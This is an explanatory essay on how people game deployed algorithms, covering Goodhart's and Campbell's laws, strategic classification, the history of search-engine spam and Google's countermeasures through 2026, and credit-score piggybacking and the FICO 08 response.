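# How users learn to game deployed algorithms, and what this predicts for AI

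## What it means to game an algorithm

Some people who plan to buy a home start using credit cards and paying them off on time because lenders treat that record as a sign of creditworthiness. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) point out in *The Algorithm Game* that this does not make anyone a more responsible debtor.

The lender's score comes from a deployed algorithm, which is a set of rules, usually run by a computer, that an organisation uses to make real decisions about people. These decisions include who gets a loan, which shop appears first in a list of results and which driver gets the next trip. The platform is the organisation that runs the algorithm and can change it. The user population is everyone whose treatment depends on the algorithm, including borrowers who have never heard of the firm that scores them.

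A platform usually cares about a quality that it cannot observe. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, so it relies on a proxy, a measurable feature that has correlated with repayment in the past. The alternative is to stop sorting people by merit or risk. The United States picks diversity visa applicants at random within each country, so nobody gains by looking more deserving. Any platform that does sort people has to use a proxy that differs from the quality, and users can improve their standing on the proxy without improving the quality itself.

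### Gaming and its neighbours

Gaming means changing an algorithm's inputs to get a better decision without changing the quality the platform wants to measure. Improvement means changing behaviour in a way that raises both the score and the quality behind it. Bambauer and Zarsky imagine a scheme that rates people's health from their food purchases and from a Fitbit, a wearable device that records steps and heart rate. Members who start exercising and eating well get a better rating and better health, while those who buy carrots without eating them and put the Fitbit on the dog get only the better rating. Putting the Fitbit on the dog is an exploit, which is a specific, repeatable way of gaming one system that others can copy.

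A step count is the same whether a person or a dog took the steps. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) bases its model on this problem. In its model, whether people truly qualify depends on their mix of improvement and gaming, but the algorithm receives only the reported values.

Fraud overlaps with gaming. A taxpayer who reports a false income changes an input without changing the underlying facts, and Volkswagen did the same when software in some of its cars gave false emissions readings during inspections. Both acts are gaming and also deceit. Buying carrots for show is gaming too, but it involves no false statement. An act counts as gaming because of what happened to the quality being measured, whereas fraud depends on the law and on what the person claimed.

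Someone who games an algorithm leaves the system as it is and works through the inputs it accepts from everyone. An outside attacker changes the system itself, for example by breaking into a lender's database and editing a credit file. Bambauer and Zarsky therefore reserve the word "gaming" for deliberate acts by the people the algorithm assesses.

Protest can count as gaming an algorithm, but it is better treated separately. In 2016 more than a million Facebook users checked in at Standing Rock, the site of a protest against an oil pipeline, after a rumour that police were using Facebook to identify the protesters. Most of these users were not trying to influence a police decision about themselves. They wanted to make check-ins useless for identifying protesters, and so to shield the people who really were there.

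### Three borderline cases

A borrower who owes $2,000 on a card might pay it off from savings the week before applying for a loan. The recorded debt falls by $2,000, but so do the savings, so the borrower is hardly better able to repay. If the balance climbs again after the loan comes through, the payoff was gaming. Part of the improvement is real if the borrower keeps the balance at zero and stops paying card interest. Bambauer and Zarsky allow for such mixed cases, and still call them gaming when the quality being estimated improves only trivially compared with the estimate.

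Changes to a web page are harder to classify, and those that count as gaming are not always harmful. Suppose a clinic replaces "myocardial infarction" on its page with "heart attack", the words its patients type into a search engine. The page has improved, because patients who find it now understand it better. If the clinic also adds the names of illnesses it does not treat, the page matches more searches without answering them, and that is gaming. But some rewording only helps a search engine recognise that a page is relevant. This is also gaming under the definition, because the page itself is no better, yet it makes the ranking more accurate. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, reach a similar result in a mathematical model of a platform and a user who interact repeatedly. As long as the algorithm stays fixed and the two sides' interests are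 close enough, a user who behaves strategically can leave the platform better off.

A driver who refuses a trip because the fare does not cover the fuel is not gaming the algorithm. The refusal gives the company accurate information about what the trip is worth to a driver. The same refusal can be gaming when the driver makes it because of how the algorithm works. Cen and colleagues describe Uber drivers who cancel low-paying rides they would normally accept, because they have learned that the algorithm does not penalise excessive cancellations. Drivers who log off together at an airport to push up the fare are a plainer case. A refusal is strategic if the driver would have acted differently under a different algorithm. This test is clear in principle, but a platform that has only the record of cancellations cannot apply it to any single driver.

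The driver's case suggests that a list made in advance of which features people can only fake and which they can only improve won't stay accurate for long. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) does not use such a list. In its model, people can either fake or improve the same feature, and which changes count as manipulation depends on the rule the platform has deployed.

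### When gaming pays

A person games an algorithm when the gain from a more favorable decision exceeds what they give up to change the feature. Formal models of strategic classification, the mathematical study of people who adapt to a sorting rule, start from this condition. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) traces it to papers by Brückner and Scheffer (2011) and Hardt and colleagues (2016).

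Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of at least 650, approval is worth $300 to each applicant, and applicants can game their scores for $10 a point. Applicants will do so only if they are fewer than 30 points short. If someone then finds a method that costs $5 a point, that limit doubles to 60 points.

| Score before gaming | Points short | Cost at $10 a point | Cost at $5 a point |
|---|---|---|---|
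| 640 | 10 | $100: games | $50: games |
| 625 | 25 | $250: games | $125: games |
| 610 | 40 | $400: does not | $200: games |
| 580 | 70 | $700: does not | $350: does not |

A person's best response is the behaviour that leaves them best off, given the rule in force and the money and effort it takes to change. For the applicant at 610, the best response switches from doing nothing to gaming as soon as the cheaper method becomes available, even though the lender has changed nothing.

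Gaming can take information, time and effort as well as money. Bambauer and Zarsky expect richer and better-educated people to have the advantage in most cases, except where poorer people have more time or a stronger motive. Some people will not lie on a form even when the lie is legal and hurts nobody, and this reluctance can deter them as much as a very large expense would. Two applicants with the same score can therefore have different best responses, so the lender selects partly for willingness to game.

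*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a choice between improvement, which takes more effort but is reliable, and manipulation, which takes less effort but may fail. People just below the cut-off choose manipulation, whatever the model's other settings. If improvement takes little enough effort, people further down choose to improve. If it takes a great deal of effort, everyone who acts at all manipulates. Moving the cut-off changes the points at which people switch from one choice to another, but which of these patterns appears depends only on how much effort each action takes and how effective it is.

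Many decisions set an amount, such as a credit limit, so people choose how much to game as well as whether to. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies a formula that multiplies each feature by a weight. In a simple version with one feature of weight β, inflating the feature by an amount a gains a person βa and costs them (c/2)a². The best response is a = β/c, which grows with the weight and shrinks as c rises. Every prediction is then too high by β²/c. A statistician who knows c can subtract that amount from everyone's result, so the manipulation gains people nothing, but they still have to bear its cost because anyone who stopped would get too low a prediction. This correction works because everyone faces the same known cost. If costs differ in ways the statistician cannot observe, a uniform deduction will be too large for some people and too small for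 others.

The condition also explains why, much of the time, nobody games an algorithm. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) argues that people can game decision algorithms only in a narrow range of situations, even when the platform discloses a good deal about its rules. For example, a loan applicant may know that a lender rewards ten years of steady income and still have no easy way to produce it. The paper disputes the claim by some companies and governments that opacity, the practice of keeping a rule secret or hard to infer, is a necessary protection.

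### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

In the 1970s, social scientists noticed that measurements tend to become unreliable once somebody acts on them. Three of their statements still frame the subject, and writers often treat them as a single claim.

In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by measures of the money supply, and each tended to pick the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to involve the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart drew the lesson in a paper for a conference in Sydney that July: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia lists the paper as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account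 of the episode, Goodhart calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that such regularities can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in place when someone collected the data.

The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 restatement. It is much broader than the original remark, which was about statistical relationships in monetary policy.

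The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, proposed what is now called Campbell's law: the more officials rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure people will face to manipulate it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to track. He described his evidence as mostly anecdotal, but he gave clear examples. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions on the final test. Police departments under pressure to solve more crimes offered burglars lighter treatment for confessing to further burglaries, some of which the burglars had probably not committed, so the deals distorted both the crime statistics and their punishment.

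In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas made a more technical argument about how economic forecasters predicted the effects of new policies. They described the economy with an equation, estimated its parameters, θ, from past data, and held them fixed when the policy changed. Lucas objected that θ summarises decisions by people who take the current policy into account. The parameters are therefore a function of the policy, θ(λ), and change when the policy λ does. Past data might show, for instance, that output rises when prices rise faster than people expect. If a government tries to exploit this with permanently higher inflation, people will come to expect it, and the extra output will disappear.

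The Lucas critique assumes only that people respond sensibly to a changed policy, and nobody in the inflation example cheats or fakes a figure. This makes the critique the closest precursor of the gain-against-cost condition. Goodhart's law isn't based on such a mechanism, but Goodhart considers it somewhat more general because it also covers the authorities, who may overlook manipulation so that they can report that a target was met. Campbell adds damage to the activity itself, as would happen if a member of the health scheme gave up swimming for walks because walks produce steps.

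All of them leave open whether people respond by gaming or by improving. If every member of the scheme took up exercise, the step count could still predict health. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) start from this distinction. Some of the effort people put into a better score is gaming and some is self-improvement, and the design of the rule affects which they choose.

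### From one user to a population

One person who puts a Fitbit on a dog barely affects the health scheme's statistics. Step counts stop predicting health only when many people do the same kind of thing, and a population can reach that point in ways that a single clever user can't.

Users pool their trials, sometimes without meaning to. Suppose one attempt in a thousand uncovers a working exploit. A user who makes ten attempts has about a 1% chance of finding one. If a thousand users each make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is above 99.99%. When they share what they find, others can easily copy the exploit because the platform applies the same rule to everybody. Bambauer and Zarsky note that human judges differ from one another and are less consistent, which makes machines easier to game systematically. A trick that works on one loan officer may fail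 with another, but one that works on a scoring formula works for every applicant in the same position until someone changes the formula.

Intermediaries, businesses that sell exploits or carry them out for others, lower the cost further. No applicant would spend $50,000 on research to win a loan worth $300, but a firm with a thousand customers can recover that sum by charging each one $50. Courses that prepare pupils for the SAT, the American college entrance test, are a familiar and legal example.

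The contest between a platform and its users tends to run through four stages. Someone finds an exploit, others copy or buy it, and the platform notices and responds, often with a patch (a change to the algorithm or its rules meant to end the exploit). Users then study the new rule, and the cycle begins again. In a hypothetical example from Cen and colleagues, Facebook users learn that their likes affect what the site shows them and begin to like posts selectively. The company switches to measuring the time people spend on each post, which it expects to reflect their interests more accurately. Once users find out, they change how they scroll, and that measure becomes unreliable too. Researchers have already documented TikTok users adjusting their scrolling in this way.

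Platforms can also add more proxies, introduce some randomness, change the weights often, or favour features that people cannot easily alter. Each of these makes gaming harder or its reward less certain. Cen and colleagues prefer algorithms under which users gain nothing by behaving strategically. Economists call such a rule incentive-compatible, meaning that the behaviour the platform wants is also what serves the user best.

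## Search engines since the late 1990s: links and pages made for rank

A search engine is meant to rank the most useful pages first, but it cannot measure usefulness directly, so it relies on a proxy. The first web search engines used word counts, a method borrowed from library databases. A document scored higher the more often it contained the words of the query, with less credit for words that appear in almost every document. This method suits scientific abstracts, whose authors rarely care where their work ranks in a search. On the web, a high rank brought visitors and money, and a page's author controlled every word that the engine counted.

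Site owners responded with keyword stuffing, repeating likely search terms to raise a page's score. Suppose an engine scores pages by the share of their words that match the query. A 500-word page that mentions "mortgage" five times scores 1%. If its owner adds 95 more copies of the word in white letters on a white background, the score rises to about 17%, but the page looks the same to readers.

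*The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page's 1998 paper on the Google prototype at Stanford University, reported that site owners were abusing any text that search engines read and visitors did not see. Numerous companies already specialised in such manipulation. Keyword matching also failed when nobody was manipulating it. One major engine answered the query "Bill Clinton" with a page containing only a picture and a three-word insult, because the method favours very short pages made up mostly of the query. In November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial engines listed itself among the first ten results for its own name.

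### PageRank and the link farm

Brin and Page looked for a proxy that a page's author could not simply type in. They treated each link as a citation and gave more weight to citations from pages that were themselves well cited. Their score, PageRank, is defined for a page A as

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

Here T1 to Tn are the pages that link to A, C(T) is the number of links on page T, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. With d at 0.85, a page's score is 0.15, which it gets even if no page links to it, plus 0.85 times the sum of the shares it receives. Because the scores depend on one another, a computer starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change. In 1998 a medium-sized workstation could do this for 26 million pages in a few hours. If every page has at least one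 outgoing link, the average score is 1.

A spammer can write anything on their own page but cannot add a link to Yahoo's homepage, which is why links were harder to fake than words. They can, however, create new pages. A link farm is a group of pages that exist only to link to a target. Take a thousand pages that nobody else links to. Each has a score of 0.15, and if each carries a single link, to the target, then

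target = 0.15 + 0.85 × 1,000 × 0.15 = 127.65

The target now scores about 128 times the average. It does better still by linking back to the farm. Let x be the target's score and y the score of each farm page:

y = 0.15 + 0.85x/1,000

x = 0.15 + 0.85 × 1,000y

Substituting the first equation into the second gives x = 127.65 + 0.7225x, so 0.2775x = 127.65 and x = 460. Each farm page rises to 0.541. Together the 1,001 pages hold 460 + 541 = 1,001 points, which is still an average of 1. The farm has collected on one page the 0.15 that the formula gives to every page, and each page added to the farm raises the target's score by about 0.46. When a page costs almost nothing to make, this easily meets the condition for gaming to be worthwhile.

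Brin and Page mention a variation in which the search engine gives a starting score only to a chosen page or group of pages. They thought this could make deliberate manipulation "nearly impossible". Pages in a link farm would then start at zero and have no score to pass on. But the search engine would have to decide which pages to trust, and a spammer could still pay a trusted site for a link.

### Paid links and Google bombs

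Links were sold openly by 2002, when an Oklahoma company called Search King began selling placements on websites at prices based on the sites' PageRank. Google cut Search King's score within weeks. The company sued, and in 2003 a federal court dismissed the case, ruling that a PageRank is an opinion protected by the First Amendment. The decision gave Google wide legal freedom in the United States to demote anyone it suspected, but the trade continued because buyers and sellers learned to keep their deals private.

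A second exploit used the wording of links. Google credited the text of a link to the page it pointed to, because other people often describe a page better than its author does, and because this let it find images and other files that contain no text. If enough people linked to a page with the same phrase, the page could rank for words that appeared nowhere on it. In late 2003 bloggers used this to make George W. Bush's official biography the first result for "miserable failure". These pranks became known as Google bombs. They were an early form of algorithmic collective action, in which many users coordinate their behaviour or data to change an algorithm's output.

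The Bush bomb worked for about three years. Google announced a patch in January 2007, partly because people had mistaken the result for the company's own political opinion. Google counted fewer than a hundred well-known bombs, so a patch aimed at them put few ordinary sites at risk. Paid commercial links were much harder to distinguish from honest ones.

### J.C. Penney, Panda and Penguin

In February 2011, *The New York Times* reported that the American department store J.C. Penney had spent months at or near the top of Google's results for "dresses", "bedding", "area rugs" and many other ordinary terms. A search specialist working with the newspaper found thousands of links to the store on unrelated websites, many of them nearly abandoned. After the newspaper showed Google the evidence, Google manually demoted the store, and one listing fell from first place to 71st in about two hours.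 J.C. Penney denied any knowledge of the links and dismissed its search consultant.

The exploit lasted through a whole holiday season and ended because outsiders noticed it. Penalizing J.C. Penney did little about the other sites doing the same. *J.C. Penney's 'tawdry' search scam*, a collection of reactions in The Week, quoted the journalist Matt Rosoff, who thought there were "tens of thousands" of them.

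Later that month Google released Panda, a change aimed at sites with large amounts of thin or copied text. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) describes it as Google's first major publicly announced update. Its best-known targets were content farms, companies that paid writers small sums to produce articles on whatever people were searching for. Demand Media, the most prominent, had started in 2006, about five years before Google responded. Google expected Panda to change the results of nearly 12% of American searches. At that scale it also hit sites it was not meant for, including the technology news site Cult of Mac, which lost its rankings and recovered them within days. Most owners who thought Google had misjudged their sites did not recover as quickly.

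Penguin followed in April 2012, ten years after Search King, and targeted link schemes and keyword stuffing. It demoted sites that appeared to have bought links, so a site could be demoted for links that a former consultant had set up or that a rival had bought to harm it. In October 2012 Google gave owners a tool for disowning links, but a site that had cleaned up still had to wait for Google to run Penguin again. The longest wait was from October 2014 to September 2016. After that Google ran Penguin continuously and mostly ignored bad links instead of demoting the sites they pointed to.

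Ignoring bought links, rather than demoting the sites that buy them, protects innocent sites but deters buyers less. Suppose a package of links costs $1,000, earns $5,000 if Google misses it, and has a 70% chance of detection. If Google merely ignores the links it detects, the buyer gains $500 on average (0.3 × $5,000 − $1,000) and will buy. If detection also brings a demotion that costs $10,000, the buyer loses $6,500 on average and will not buy. But a site that Google accuses by mistake suffers the same demotion. In 2024, twelve years after Penguin, *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* still described link spam as probably the most common forbidden tactic.

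### The optimizers' defence

Professionals call this work search engine optimization, or SEO, and object to being treated as spammers. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) sets out the usual distinction between "white hat" techniques, which search engines approve, and "black hat" techniques, which they try to detect and punish. Approved techniques include giving a page a clear title, making it load quickly and using the words that searchers use. Much of this also makes the page better for visitors. Google publishes advice on how to use the approved techniques.

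Search engine optimization is too common to equate with spam. Fortune (2024) put the industry's size at $76 billion a year. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, cite an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use some form of it. They accept the optimizers' main point that the work makes good pages easier to find, but add that it raises the rank of bad pages just as well.

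There is little direct evidence on whether searchers gain overall. Bevendorff and colleagues cite a user study of medical websites by Schultheiß and others, in which people judged the more heavily optimized pages to show less expertise. This is only weak evidence against the defence, because pages that seem less expert may still be accurate, and sites with less expertise may have more reason to optimize. The defence is most convincing for a good page that an engine would otherwise overlook. It is weaker where many sites compete for the same query and each has to optimize just to keep its place.

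### A year of product searches

Bevendorff and colleagues also measured the contest in the most detail. They studied product reviews because many review sites carry affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader clicks and buys. (The site's owner publishes these reviews, unlike the fake customer reviews on marketplaces.) Such a site may do better by investing in its ranking than by testing products.

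The researchers wrote 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results for each from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They did this once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from late October 2022 to September 2023, a period in which Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research engine that ranks a fixed archive of 200 million popular pages by their words alone. They also sorted the most frequent sites into categories such as magazines, shops and spam.

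| Search engine | Results with affiliate links | Spam among the most frequent sites |
|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% |

Only 2.35% of pages in the whole archive had affiliate links, but most pages in the archive are not reviews, so ChatNoir's 18% is a fairer comparison with the commercial engines. That comparison still slightly favors ChatNoir, because it found fewer reviews than they did. Its spam figure is probably low partly because nobody optimizes pages for it.

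Pages nearer the top of the commercial results had, on average, more affiliate links and longer, more repetitive text. The correlations with rank are close to perfect because they were calculated from averages over all pages at each rank. None of the features could predict where an individual page would rank.

Google's updates often removed spam sites from its results immediately or within two weeks, and the August and September 2022 updates together removed several entirely. The 95th percentile of affiliate links per Google result also fell sharply after September 2022 and again after updates in February and April 2023. Bevendorff and colleagues call Google's gains "mostly short-lived" without giving a duration, but affiliate pages slowly regained ground in the seven weeks to five months between those three updates.

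Some of the decline in spam lasted. Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the beginning. Affiliate links in Bing's results fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, though the researchers could not tell whether Bing had acted against spam or Google's updates had driven spam sites out of business. Over the same year, the variety of words on a page fell steadily in all three engines' results, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that quality had not improved. The measure is rough, since longer texts repeat more words whatever their quality, and no readers rated the pages.

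*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) covers the following months with a different measure, the average quality of the websites in Google's results. Google completed three general updates and two spam updates during the study period. Only about 36% of the addresses returned for a query in October 2023 still appeared in March 2024, yet average quality hardly changed. This fits the earlier finding that new sites replace the ones an update removes, though the averages could hide larger changes for particular kinds of query.

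### The 2024 policies

Magazines were the most common type of site to enter Google's top 30 during the product study. Bevendorff and colleagues took this as a hint that an established publication could profit from adding a separate, low-quality review section. In March 2024, Google announced rules against two such shortcuts, mass-producing pages and renting out a site's reputation.

The first rule covers pages made in bulk mainly to rank, whether people or software write them. Google's older rule focused on automatically generated text, which had become hard to recognise. Content farms had made such pages since the 2000s, and the new rule came about sixteen months after the release of ChatGPT made their text almost free to produce. Sites now also use these pages to influence AI-written answers. Google reported in April 2024 that its changes had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results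 by 45%, but did not publish the measurement behind the figure.

Google's broader effort against pages written for search engines had already hurt sites that were not spam. Many independent publishers lost most of their visitors after its "helpful content" update of September 2023. PPC Land, a trade publication strongly critical of Google, reported that the company later met with some of these publishers, acknowledged that it had unintentionally damaged good sites, and offered neither compensation nor a quick recovery.

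The second rule concerns what the industry calls parasite SEO. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* gives the example of a payday lender that pays a respected website to publish its material, which then ranks because of the site's reputation. The site's owner acts as an intermediary by renting out that reputation. Google made the rule in response to complaints from users, which it said in November 2025 had come "several years ago".

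Enforcement began in the United States in May 2024 but reached Europe only in January 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) reported that coupon pages on German news sites then disappeared from the top results for discount codes. By then, Google had also decided that a host's oversight of the material was no excuse if the main aim was to exploit the site's ranking, as Search Engine Land reported. In *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), Google warned that moving penalised pages to another part of the same site might count as evasion and bring wider penalties.

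### Europe's challenge to the penalties

Publishers argued that the rule punished them for an ordinary way of earning money. News organisations have long carried sponsored sections and affiliate reviews, and a manual demotion could remove one of these from search almost overnight (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*). The German media company ActMeraki complained to the European Commission in April 2025. In November the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, a law that regulates the largest platforms, into whether Google gave publishers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search results (SCL, 2025, *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google*). A breach could cost Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

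Google replied that the investigation would reward bad actors. It said that smaller creators supported the rule because they compete with pages that rank well on their host site's reputation, and that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim. The two sides were partly talking about different pages, since Google's examples were payday loans and weight-loss pills, while the publishers had in mind commercial sections they considered legitimate. A coupon page on a newspaper's website can be useful to readers even if it ranks well because of the newspaper's name.

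Google changed this policy in August 2026. Under its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), a manual penalty no longer affects results for searches made from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein), though the demotion still applies elsewhere. There, Google may instead separate the section from its host site, so that over time the section ranks on its own. Some sites can also take a dispute to mediation if Google rejects their request for reconsideration.

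Meijer (2026), in *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*, reported that a Commission spokesman welcomed "the repeal of this policy" and said the Commission would monitor what replaced it. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, points out that demotion pushes a page below where it would otherwise rank, while separation removes the reason it ranked so high. The two may leave a casino section on a university's website in much the same position, so "repeal" overstates the change. Like Google's later treatment of bought links, separation does less harm to a publisher whom Google has misjudged, but it also leaves a spammer with less to lose. Google has not said how long separation takes, so a rented section could keep earning money until it takes effect.

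### Spam updates and rank trackers in 2026

Google continued to release spam updates through 2026, including the third of the year in August and another in September. It also appears to have begun interfering with how optimizers learn. Many of them rely on rank trackers, services that run thousands of automated searches and report where each site ranks. Optimizers test a possible exploit by changing a page and checking the tracker to see whether its position moves.

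*User First Intelligence*, a November 2026 study of search data, cites trade-press reports that since September Google has been serving suspected trackers altered results that replace the tracked sites with social media sites and forums. One tracker found this in 8% of the pages it collected after 13 September. Ahrefs, a large supplier of search data, put the share at 5% to 20%, depending on the provider. If the reports are right, Google is actively making its ranking harder to infer by giving false results to those who study it. Researchers who collect results automatically, as Bevendorff and colleagues did, could receive the same false results, which would make it harder for them to measure whether Google's spam updates work.

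## Credit scores since the 1990s: rented credit histories and adjusted behaviour

American borrowers can rent a stranger's credit history, much as a payday lender can publish on a respected website to get a search ranking it did not earn. This appeals to borrowers because most of what goes into a credit score takes years to build.

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt. The best-known American one is the FICO score, which runs from 300 to 850 and is produced by FICO, a company formerly called Fair Isaac. Credit bureaus, which collect payment records from lenders, apply the formula to their files. Each lender chooses which version of the score to use and what minimum to require. A new formula therefore takes effect only as lenders adopt it, whereas Google can change its ranking for everyone at once.

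Economists at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, built their own credit score by imitating the industry's methods, as *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes in detail. Their model predicts whether a person will be at least 90 days late on any account within 18 months, using a selection from 312 facts about the person's credit record, such as the age of the oldest account. It has separate formulas for people with at most two accounts, people with serious past problems and everyone else.

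Some of these facts are much easier to change than others. Someone with savings can pay down a card balance in a day, but a missed payment stays on an American credit report for seven years, and an account takes years to age. People can get around this by using somebody else's account.

### A rule made for married women

In the early 1970s, American women complained that they could not get credit because lenders reported accounts they shared with their husbands under the husband's name alone. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, and the Federal Reserve put it into effect the next year through Regulation B. Part of the regulation covers authorized users, who may use a cardholder's account but are not liable for the debt. When the authorized user is the cardholder's spouse, the lender must report the account under both names. Any lender who later assesses the spouse must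 consider that history if it is available.

Lenders generally reported every authorized user without noting which ones were spouses. This was legal, and it helped parents who added a child to a card to start the child's credit history. But it meant that the companies building scores could not tell a spouse from a stranger. To be sure of counting spouses, they had to count everyone, and FICO gave these accounts the same weight as a person's own. The new user's record also showed the account's whole history, no matter when the person joined. In 2007, a 19-year-old added to a card from 1987 could acquire a payment record that began before they were born.

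That year companies began to sell authorized-user places on other people's credit cards. The buyer paid a fee, and the company gave part of it to a cardholder with a good record, who added the buyer to the account. The buyer received neither a card nor the account number, so could not spend anything. This exploit became known as piggybacking. An authorized-user entry can be good evidence about a wife who helps manage the account, but it is no evidence about a stranger who paid to be listed.

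### What a rented account is worth

Avery and colleagues estimated the gain from a random sample of about 300,000 credit records from 2003, of which 232,467 held enough information to score. They added an imaginary card to each of these records and recalculated the scores. The card was opened in March 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. The scores are percentiles, so someone with a score of 40 ranks above about 40% of the population.

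The average gain was 6.9 points, but people whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points, from an average of 37.9, and people with at most two accounts of their own rose from 44.6 to 64.0. Lenders sort borrowers into bands, from subprime (the riskiest) through near-prime to prime. The imaginary card lifted more than a quarter of all subprime borrowers into near-prime. Among subprime borrowers with at most two accounts, 46.8% reached near-prime and another 3.6% reached prime. The card did much less to repair bad records, and only 7.9% of subprime borrowers with two or more recent delinquencies moved up to near-prime. These figures are near the top of what a buyer could expect, since only about a tenth of real accounts were as old as the imaginary card and about a tenth had as high a limit.

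Claims about how much piggybacking raises scores conflict, partly because a borrower with hardly any credit record has much more to gain than one with a string of missed payments. American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update* reported that a single account could add as much as 400 points to older versions of the FICO score. But FICO, giving evidence for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, said that in its simulations clean accounts rarely lifted low scores into the 700s within a short time. Piggybacking companies advertised to people with poor credit, many of whom had the least to gain.

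### A patch, a reversal and slow enforcement

On 5 June 2007 Fair Isaac announced that FICO 08, the next version of its score, would ignore authorized-user accounts. It blamed "a new kind of credit repair service" that sold other people's credit histories. American Banker's *Crackdown on Piggybacking Creates Unintentional Woes* reported that major lenders had asked for the change. Inman (2007), a property news service, reported some critics' view that scores had become less useful because they were so easy to manipulate, and that lenders' heavy reliance on them had contributed to the rise in subprime defaults.

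The patch would have ended piggybacking, but it would also have erased the credit histories of real spouses. In late July 2008 Fair Isaac told Congress that it had changed its mind, according to Consumerist's *Credit Score Piggybacking Saved From Death* (2008). Fair Isaac (2008) estimated that more than 50 million Americans were legitimate authorized users. It said it could now limit the effect of tampering while keeping their accounts in the formula, which would help lenders comply with the 1974 act. Authorized-user accounts still raised scores under FICO 08, but much less than under older versions.

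The original patch, which removed authorized-user accounts from the score, would have made lenders' predictions only slightly less accurate. Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without these accounts and compared how well the two versions separated people who kept up payments on new accounts from people who fell behind. A standard measure of this is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap at any score between the share of bad borrowers who fall below it and the share of good borrowers who do. A perfect model would reach 100. Removing the accounts lowered the statistic from 57.1 to 57.0. Accuracy fell more for people with thin or short records, and the authorized users among them also lost four or five points on average from their scores. The data come from before companies began selling places on accounts, so they show how informative ordinary authorized-user accounts were,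 and rented accounts would only have made this information less reliable.

By 2003 the problem behind the 1975 rule had also faded. Married women had an average of 16.69 accounts of their own, and married men had 16.72. Rebuilding the model without authorized-user accounts lowered authorized users' average score by no more than one point in any demographic group. But the rule was still in force, so Fair Isaac needed a patch that complied with it.

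Even the patch FICO settled on spread slowly. A manager at TransUnion, one of the credit bureaus, told American Banker that lenders could take years to switch to a new score. In early 2025, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy a large share of American mortgages, still relied on versions older than FICO 08.

In March 2020, thirteen years after the trade began, the FTC reached a settlement with BoostMyScore, a Colorado company that charged between $325 and $4,000 for each account. The FTC said the company had promised gains of 100 to 120 points in two to six weeks. The agency also said it "has never determined that credit piggybacking is legal" (Orrick, 2020). But the charges concerned advance fees and promises the company could not support, so the case protected the buyers more than the lenders they hoped to mislead. ACA International's *FTC said the credit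 repair company promised “huge” credit score increases* (2020) reports a judgment of $6.6 million. The defendants could not afford the full sum, and the FTC agreed to suspend part of it once they had paid $64,863.

In December 2019 the company's chief executive sold another credit repair business a database of 220 willing cardholders, who had 524 accounts between them. *FTC Shuts Down Credit Repair Using Tradelines, Piggybacking, and Identity Theft Reports* describes the agency's later case against the buyers, which alleged that they knew the FTC was already investigating the seller. A later settlement over a scheme that included piggybacking brought a judgment of $18.9 million, and the operators had made more than $15 million, according to State AG Report's *FTC Settles With Operators of Alleged Credit Repair Scheme*.

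### Lenders and the 620 cut-off

Lenders adapted to credit scores too. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac advised them to take particular care with applicants who scored below 620, and that number became a common cut-off. In the following years lenders sold more and more of their subprime mortgages to investors through securitization, in which a firm pools thousands of loans and sells shares in the repayments. Investors received the credit score and some other recorded facts, but not what a loan officer might learn in conversation, such as that the applicant was about to lose a job. A lender who planned to sell a loan therefore had much less reason to ask about such things than to check the score.

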